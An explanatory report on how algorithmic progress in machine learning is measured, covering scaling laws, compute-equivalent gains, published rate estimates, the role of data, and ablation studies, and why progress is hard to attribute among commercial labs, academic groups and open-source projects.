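# Where algorithmic progress in machine learning comes from: commercial labs, academic groups and open-source projects, and how each contribution is measured

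## What algorithmic progress is, and what counts as its source

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the reduction over time in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better methods, and many studies also count better data. For language models, most estimates put the reduction at several-fold per year. Commercial labs, academic groups and open-source projects have all contributed, but no study has yet produced a full split among the three. This is partly because companies keep much of their work private, and partly because "progress" and "source" each have more than one reasonable meaning, and the split depends on which meanings are used.

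### Training, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular tasks or train it to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats pretraining as the phase that creates a model's capabilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out, though it acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur this distinction.

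The usual measure for the first phase is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that developers held back from training. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over the whole text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the perplexity of a choice between two equally likely options.

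Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, and OpenAI notes that developers evaluate on different datasets. Loss also doesn't reflect some improvements. For example, step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss, which is one reason some studies use benchmark scores instead.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard model, it is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

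A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to these quantities. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws in which loss falls smoothly as parameters, data or compute grow. The version that most later work uses comes from the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues:

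L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. With the constants commonly quoted for this law (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a predicted loss of about 1.94, or a perplexity of roughly 7. Doubling the number of parameters shrinks the second term by about a fifth and does not change the other two, so each further improvement of the same size takes more additional parameters than the last.

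The law also shows that algorithmic progress doesn't require a new architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended that the compute used to train an earlier model, Gopher, go instead to a model four times smaller, trained on four times as many tokens. The product ND, and so the compute, stays the same while the predicted loss falls. Developers only had to divide an existing budget differently, which counts as algorithmic progress like any other change of method.

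### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Comparing such different changes requires a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to rise to match an innovation's benefit without using it. Their procedure compares two models trained with the same compute C, the first without the innovation and the second with it. The researcher then estimates the larger compute C′ at which the old method would match the second model's better performance, and calculates the gain as C′/C.

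Suppose an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs half as much. The new method has a gain of 2. A second, independent improvement with a gain of 1.5 lowers the requirement from 5 × 10²⁰ to about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a third of the original requirement, so the combined gain is 3, the product of the two gains. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. A developer who trains with 10²¹ FLOP and uses both improvements therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP relative to the old method.

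The assumption that gains are independent can fail. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adam, an optimiser that saves compute when developers train transformers (the architecture behind current language models). But builders of the best older recurrent networks mostly preferred other optimisers. A gain measured in one setting may not carry over to another, and improvements that overlap or depend on each other can yield less together than the product of their separate gains.

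Some gains also change with the size of the training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at a baseline level of compute but helps a great deal at a higher one. In this report, a scale-dependent innovation is one whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues accordingly define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A figure for such an innovation means little unless the researcher also states the compute level of the measurement and the older method used as the baseline.

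### Why shares use logarithms

When gains multiply, there is no obvious way to say what share of the progress came from each method, because a method's share of the compute saved depends on the order in which the methods arrive. The earlier gains of 2 and 1.5 together save two thirds of the original compute. If the method with the gain of 2 arrives first, it saves half of the original compute, which is 75% of the total saving. If it arrives second, it saves a third of the original compute, which is 50% of the total saving.

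Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition: log 2 + log 1.5 = log 3. The method with a gain of 2 gets a share of log 2/log 3, or 63%, and the other gets 37%, whichever came first. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. Gundlach and colleagues state a single innovation's contribution this way, as do Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

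Because these shares are calculated from logarithms, an innovation with a tenfold gain accounts for one third of a 1,000-fold total gain, although 10 is only a hundredth of 1,000. The shares cover only gains in efficiency, not growth in physical compute. If developers increase physical compute tenfold while methods improve threefold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and better methods account for log 3/log 30, or about 32%, of that growth.

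When gains depend on scale, each innovation's share of the progress does too. Suppose one innovation has a constant gain of 2, and another has a gain of 2 in a small run but 20 in a very large one. Each accounts for half of the progress in the small run, but the scale-dependent innovation accounts for 81% in the large run. If a university group had devised one and a company the other, the split between academia and industry would shift by 31 percentage points between the runs, even though each had contributed the same innovation. When gains interact, the logarithms of the separately measured gains also no longer add up to the logarithm of the total, so someone has to decide how to allocate the difference.

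### What the word "algorithmic" includes

Trend studies usually count any gain that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, even if it does not come from a better algorithm. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as needing less training compute for the same capability "through better algorithms or data", and concedes that the usual name is probably a misnomer. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), would rather count compute, algorithms and data separately. The choice affects who is credited with progress, since the people who filter web text or commission expert-written examples are often not the people who design architectures.

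Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, makes the definition even harder to apply. The smaller model may need very little training compute of its own, but training the larger one took a great deal. Counting only the smaller model's compute credits its developer with a large efficiency gain, part of which comes from the training of the larger model.

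Three other kinds of improvement often fall outside the measurements. Ho and colleagues study only pretraining, which excludes improvements in post-training. Others study the efficiency of running a finished model (inference), which may improve for different reasons. And because the standard unit is the operation, a method that performs the same operations faster has no compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which computes a central step of the transformer with less time and energy.

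### Three sources and their borders

A commercial lab is a company that develops models, whether or not it publishes its methods or releases its weights (the trained parameters). An academic group consists of researchers at a university or public research institute. An open-source project is a public codebase, dataset or competition that outsiders can inspect and contribute to, whoever employs them. The categories overlap because the first two are defined by employer and the third by how people work. If a company engineer contributes an improvement to a public codebase, a careful count has to include it under both commercial labs and open-source projects.

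People are most often confused about companies that share a lot of their work. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have released the weights of leading models together with detailed papers. Both are still commercial labs, so an innovation by their staff is a commercial contribution even when anyone can download the result. Companies have business and political reasons to release weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the French company Mistral AI, which presents its open models as a means to national sovereignty in AI.

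Three kinds of openness need separate names:

- A method is published when its developer has described it in enough detail for others to use. The weights of the model in question may stay private.
- A model is open-weight when others can download its trained parameters. They can run it and adapt it, but they may learn little about how its developer made it.
- A system is open-source, under the definition that the Open Source Initiative issued in October 2024, when its developer provides the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

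Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* notes that the definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Meta's models still did not meet it, according to OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*. A system that meets the definition may not come from an open-source project in the sense used here, because a company can develop a model privately, accept no outside contributions, and publish everything at the end.

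A professor who also works for a company may list both affiliations on a paper. An analyst can then count the paper once for each side, half for each, or entirely for the first affiliation listed, and these rules can produce different totals over hundreds of papers. Funding can also change how a study is classified. Gundlach and colleagues work at MIT and Olin College, but Microsoft helped to fund two of them, so their study is academic if classified by employer and partly commercial if classified by funder. Independent research organisations such as Epoch AI fit neither the academic nor the commercial category of employer.

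Contributions to volunteer projects are the hardest to attribute to a source. Company staff may contribute in their spare time or as part of their jobs, with ideas they first tried at work, and their employers may then use the result. The public record shows an account name and a change to the code, but often not who paid for the work or where the idea originated.

Where a technique came from is a separate question from who benefits from it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) distinguish shared progress, which becomes available to all developers at about the same time, from developer-specific efficiency, a lasting advantage of one developer over others at equal compute and release date. Both terms describe who benefits. A technique that everyone uses may have come from a single company's paper, and one company's advantage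 may come from implementing academic ideas unusually well.

### From idea to adoption

Even with the categories settled, an innovation seldom has one contributor. It passes through stages, and different organisations can be responsible for each.

| Stage | What the contributor does | Where evidence may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposes the change | A first paper, a blog post or a code comment |
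| Demonstration | Shows in an experiment that the change helps | The experiments in that paper, often on small models |
| Proof at scale | Shows that it still helps in a large training run | Later papers, technical reports, internal records |
| Tool | Writes code that makes the change easy to use | Public repositories |
| Adoption | Trains a model with the change | Model reports and released code |

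Barnett (2025) had to deal with these distinctions in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in several open models. Barnett counted the experiments in the paper that introduced each method. This leaves out the earlier research the paper built on, failed attempts, work inside closed companies, and the follow-up work, often spread over several papers, that tested the method on larger models. A count of first papers therefore records ideas and demonstrations, and it favours whoever publishes early.

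The stages also require different resources. A small group with modest hardware can have an idea and test it on a small model, but few organisations outside the large companies can afford to prove it at scale. If the innovation is scale-dependent, the small test may show almost no benefit, and the organisation that runs the large test discovers most of what makes the method valuable. But a faster way to perform a mathematically identical calculation cannot change what the model learns, so its developers need many chips for a short time, not a full training run.

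In an invented but typical case, a university group proposes a new optimiser and measures a gain of 1.3 on a small model. A company tries it in a large run and reports a gain of 3. Volunteers write a fast, reliable version for a public library, and within a year most developers use it. The university had the idea, the company showed that it was worth using at commercial scale, and most of the developers who use it would not have adopted it without the volunteers' code. All three have a defensible claim to the credit, and dividing it among them requires a rule for splitting joint work.

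Adoption belongs on the list, although it adds no new knowledge, because trend estimates are based on models that somebody has trained and evaluated. An innovation therefore affects the estimates only once a developer uses it. If a method in a university thesis goes unused for five years and a company then adopts it, the gain appears under the date and name of the company's model.

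## How fast progress has been overall, and why the estimates name no source

Most later work on the overall rate starts from a study by Ho and colleagues, who compared over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. Studies of newer models mostly find faster progress, with wide uncertainty. None of these estimates divides the progress by source, because the calculations include the date of each model but not where its methods came from.

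### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues took test results from around 200 papers and evaluated another 25 models themselves. The tests measured loss on three collections of text that researchers have used for many years: WikiText-2, WikiText-103 and the Penn Treebank. Of more than 400 models, about 231 had all the information the method requires: a test result, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size.

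They then added time to the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) · exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The symbols from the original law keep their meanings. The new ones are:

- Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year.
- α_year and β_year are the rates at which the two error terms shrink over time if N and D stay the same.

A later date lowers the loss in the same way as a larger model or dataset would, so the formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it really has. The "effective" number of parameters doubles every (α/α_year) · ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/β_year) · ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months,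 because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, and the compute needed for a fixed loss would halve in the same time.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 variants of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant omits E, the loss that no model can remove, because the data were too poor to estimate it. It also assumes one constant rate of progress for the whole period. They then looked for a change in that rate around several cut-off years and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their method could have missed a smaller one.

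The two published versions of the study by Ho and colleagues report different results. The preferred variant gives a halving time of 8.4 months in the preprint (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months) and 6.1 months in the NeurIPS conference version (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3 months). The conference abstract, however, reports eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The preprint's interval corresponds to compute requirements falling by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 each year, and the abstract's to a factor of 1.5 to 64. Citing only the preprint therefore makes the estimate look much more certain than Ho and colleagues later considered it.

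At the estimated pace, better methods improved models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for roughly 42% of that growth. A second calculation attributes 5% to 40% of the fall in perplexity to better methods. A split among commercial labs, academic groups and open-source projects would divide the 22,000-fold gain. That figure comes from extending the estimated yearly rate over nine years, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain even half that large.

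### A trend with no developers in it

The formula contains no term for the developer. If a company and a university each publish a model in the same month, with the same number of parameters and amount of data, the formula predicts the same loss for both. Any difference between their actual losses is treated as unexplained error. The estimated rate of progress would also be the same whether one company or a hundred university groups had invented all the improvements.

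Ho and colleagues did add a term for one innovation, the transformer. They estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×, or about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A researcher could add a similar term for company models, but it would show which kind of developer trained the more efficient models, not where their methods came from. There is also little data. When Ho and colleagues kept only the non-transformer models, about half of the total, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could not tell whether efficiency had improved or declined.

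*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that leaving out differences between developers can also distort the overall rate. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average at that date. Developers can test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use in a large run. Method quality and run size may therefore be correlated, in which case a calculation that omits ε will attribute some of its effect to something else.

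The error can go in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more data, the calculation counts part of the methods' effect as an effect of the data, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with much better methods may be able to release the leading model without a huge dataset, and so have little reason to collect one. If that is the usual pattern, the calculation overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of 45% per year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

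Whitfill also suggests that the published rate could be nine times too high. In the formula, the rate of progress in data efficiency is β_year divided by β. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. If the experiments are right about β and nothing else changes, a threefold gain per year would shrink to about 13% per year, because the rate is an exponent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

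Whitfill proposes either running experiments that assign methods or compute at random, or looking for events that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods. Dividing progress among kinds of developer also requires a measure of ε itself, which the 2024 study doesn't have.

### Faster estimates from benchmarks

Newer studies use benchmark scores, which can also reflect improvements in post-training. But a benchmark becomes useless for comparing models once most of them get nearly everything right. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score is 50% when the two are equal. Many models have been scored on several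 of the same benchmarks, so the method can link an old, easy benchmark to a new, hard one.

They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is what they call the model's algorithmic quality. They estimated k from families of models that differ in size but share the same methods and data, then calculated b for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, the factor was about 9.

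Only three families had enough data to estimate k: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, all from Meta, with four models each. The central estimate is 5× per year using Llama's k, 4× using Llama 2's and 20× using Llama 3.1's, and the uncertainty across all three ranges from 1× to 50×. The estimate for the whole field thus depends heavily on how much extra compute improved twelve Meta models. This method gives each model its own value of b, so two developers can differ at the same date. But b includes everything apart from compute that made a model better, such as architecture, data and post-training, and it doesn't show where any of these came from.

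A still faster estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher measured only catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Other studies often combine this with frontier progress, which is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

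Scher took several scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score. For 2023 to 2025, the median slope was 16× per year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

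The individual slopes vary widely. At a score of 45 the reduction was about 30,000× per year, while at 50 it was about 2×, from a line through only two models. Part of the reason is that one inefficient model can set a very high starting point. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute, too soon for better methods to explain the difference. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result, but when Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks, and the estimate excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Scher judges the overall rate to be about 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to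 200×.

Catch-up rates are particularly hard to divide by source. A follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows from the leader's success that the goal is achievable, so part of the follower's saving depends on the leader's work. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, although developers often don't disclose distillation. Scher included them, reasoning that future developers will also learn from existing models. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but more of Scher's total depends on the leader and the follower together.

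| Estimate | What it measures | Reduction in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× in the conference abstract |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability on a combined benchmark scale | About 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up on an index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
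| Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | About 10× | 2× to 50× |

In a February 2026 review, Ho found that the error bars of published estimates for pretraining ran from about 1.1× to 300× per year. The 10× in the table is Ho's best guess, with an 80% interval, and Ho stresses that it could easily change. There is too little public data on post-training compute to properly estimate progress from post-training. Ho still considers progress of several-fold per year likely, partly because different methods agree on it and partly because of direct comparisons between models. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with OpenAI's earlier models gives 2× to 5× per year.

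Other publications draw on different parts of this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives 3× to 60×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 8.4-month halving time from the preprint. The choice of estimate greatly affects forecasts, because five years at 3× a year is a gain of about 240-fold and five years at 10× a year is 100,000-fold.

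### How much of the total is data

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10× per year, training would have become about a million times more efficient between the two releases. Ho doubts that new architectures and training algorithms could explain so much, because the two models are not that different. One possible explanation is that a few innovations save more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in experiments. Another possible explanation is that much of the gain comes from better data.

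Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, mainly by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Millidge considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, and attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to a larger dataset that is much closer to the benchmark tasks. Developers have also spent heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs, as far as Millidge could tell. The money pays for doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning.

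Millidge offers this as a view from experience and admits to having no detailed evidence. The essay proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The experimenters chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, while switching model recipes gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

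Multiplied together, the two gains would come to about 44×, but the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57× per year, or about 15× over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap substantially, so dividing the 15× between data and model recipes would require a rule for assigning the overlap.

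The experiment may also overstate the importance of data for the largest models. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering. Many changes to model design are useful mainly for keeping very large runs stable, which matters little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. On the other hand, the experiment leaves out the expert-written data in Millidge's argument and data generated by other models. It compares public recipes and public datasets, so it provides little evidence of what commercial labs have gained from private ones.

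Some gains that appear to come from better data may come from how developers use it. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach looks at attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with modern datasets. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens, while the original used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by going over a smaller dataset many times, which is less efficient than using fresh text. Gundlach therefore guesses that better data of the same quantity would account for a gain of only 2× to 4×. If so, some of the credit belongs to the people who worked out how much text a model needs, rather than those who filtered the text.

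The answer also depends on the measure. Better data can greatly improve performance on benchmarks that resemble it, but has much less effect on how well a model predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Better data therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the 2024 estimate of about 3× per year than of the benchmark-based estimates. The size of the difference is unknown, because Ho and colleagues say their formula cannot separate better data from better use of data.

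### What each component implies about sources

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the total more finely. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has never trained a language model, proposes five categories:

- Learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimisers. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes puts the gain since 2018 at probably less than 10×, or about 30% per year.
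- Methods that let models process much longer texts. Byrnes considers these very important but has no figure for them.
- Software optimisations, which make the same training run faster or cheaper on particular hardware.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and distillation.
- Changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training on human feedback, reasoning before answering, and handling images as well as text.

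Byrnes used nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training a small chatbot, to check whether these categories fit the observed fall in costs. Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Seven years later, nanochat could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, using eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for three hours. Byrnes tentatively splits this reduction of about 600× into four factors. The table adds each factor's share of the reduction on a logarithmic scale and the sources it could involve.

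| Component | Factor | Share of the total | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 25% | Commercial labs, academic groups or open-source projects |
| Software optimisations | 2.5× | 14% | Commercial labs, academic groups or open-source projects |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | Public datasets in this case, often private ones at commercial labs |

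Only two of these factors, learning algorithms (5×) and data (8×), reduce the number of operations, which is what most studies of algorithmic progress measure. Together they give 40×, or about 1.7× per year over the seven years, and data accounts for 56% of that on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes chose the factors as a plausible story that fits the total, so the 56% is no more reliable than those guesses. Gundlach splits the cost saving quite differently for an earlier GPT-2 replication, which Karpathy did in 2024 for $672, attributing about 10× to cheaper hardware, 3× to fewer operations and a little over 2× to software. Even the hardware factors differ, although Byrnes's covers two more years.

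Learning algorithms are the easiest component to trace, because developers often describe them in papers or release the code. Software optimisations inside a company may leave no public record, and they can also be counted twice. Suppose a company adds chips to its cluster, the chips spend more time waiting for each other, and its engineers then restore the original speed. The engineers have made a real contribution, but an outsider sees only that the company now has more compute. Byrnes suspects that some industry figures count this kind of work as algorithmic progress too, including the guess of about 4× per year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

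Data can count as an open-source or a commercial contribution, depending on how a developer obtained it. FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages behind nanochat, is public, so it belongs with open-source work even though staff at a company, Hugging Face, built it. Expert-written data that a lab buys for its own use is a commercial input, because the lab pays for it, decides what it should cover and can keep it from competitors. Some of the experts may be university researchers, but a physicist who writes exam questions for a data supplier is doing commercial work, just as an engineer on the lab's staff is.

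When a model is distilled from a larger one, the most important source of the efficiency gain may be the larger model's developer. If a university group distils a company's model and matches an older model with a tenth of the compute, a trend estimate will show a tenfold gain on the date of the university's model, even if the group used a standard distillation method.

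## Which innovations produced the gains: controlled experiments

Gundlach and colleagues ran the broadest set of controlled experiments on individual innovations, in a study they revised substantially in November 2026. They found that most innovations in language models have a compute-equivalent gain below 2×. The move from older recurrent networks to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the progress they could explain. Both gains grow with the size of the training run, so the 88% figure depends on extrapolating from very small runs to runs about 100,000 times larger.

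### Removing one component at a time

The method is called ablation, and it has three steps:

1. Train a model with all its modern components and record how the loss falls as compute rises.
2. Replace one component with its older equivalent and train again from scratch. Retune settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), because the old component may need different ones.
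3. Choose a loss that both versions reach, and calculate the compute-equivalent gain from the compute each version needed to get there.

Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on versions of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. At that loss, perplexity is about 200, so the models still predict text very badly.

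| Change | Purpose of the component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | Keeps internal values in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encodings | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms values inside each layer | 1.17× |
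| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Normalises with a simpler formula | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the learning rate during training | Under 1.05× |

These numbers leave out training stability, which Gundlach and colleagues say RMSNorm and the newer schedules also improve.

The results also depend on how well the experimenter tunes the older method. Plain gradient descent barely worked when Gundlach and colleagues processed more than 128 training sequences per step. With 64 sequences and settings that another study had recommended, it came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW.

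Papers that propose new methods often overstate the gains by comparing against a poorly tuned baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW. The inventors of many of these had reported them to be about twice as fast as AdamW, but after careful tuning of every optimiser, none was more than 1.4 times as fast. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so an inventor who used that recipe as the baseline could report a 2× gain that came entirely from the baseline's poor tuning.

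### Why separate gains overstate the total

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separately measured gains multiply by building a "Retro" transformer that reversed four changes made since 2017: the newer normalisation, position encodings, activation function and learning-rate schedule. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33.

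They found a similar gap when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but making all the changes together gave 7.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts of a model are designed to work together, so an old component may do more harm in a modern transformer than it did in an old one. An ablation that swaps in the old component may therefore exaggerate how much better the modern one is. They compare such an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the original Model T.

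The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33× estimate comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7×. On a logarithmic scale, the four changes delivered 23% of the predicted gain by the first estimate and 78% by the second.

### Gains that grow with compute

At the scale of these experiments, even generous assumptions leave most of the historical trend unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the measured 7.9× by estimates from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenisers, which split text into tokens. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.) The product is about 76×, far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

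They then tested whether some gains increase with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same text, tuned the learning rates separately for each architecture, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A · C^−α

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove, and C is training compute. The exponent α determines how quickly additional compute reduces the rest of the loss.

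| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

To find the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM, set their losses equal:

39.7 · C_LSTM^−0.067 = 86.2 · C_transformer^−0.093

The gain, C_LSTM / C_transformer, grows in proportion to C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C_transformer^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

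The gain from switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, two recipes for dividing a training budget between parameters and tokens, also grows with compute. As training compute C increases, the Kaplan recipe spends most of the increase on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In the Chinchilla recipe, the two grow at more similar rates, parameters as C^0.45 and tokens as C^0.55.

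Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan recipe calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and the predicted loss is 2.22. The Chinchilla recipe reaches the same loss with about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of 3.7×. By the same formulas, the recipes are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain grows to about 7× at 10²³ FLOP.

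The calculation also assumes that developers used to follow the Kaplan recipe exactly, but at least one prominent developer did not. For a budget like that of Gopher, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues compared with Chinchilla, the recipe gives around 800 billion parameters. Gopher had 280 billion and was trained on more data than the recipe recommends. Switching from Gopher's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's gives a gain of about 4×, compared with about 14× from a strict Kaplan balance.

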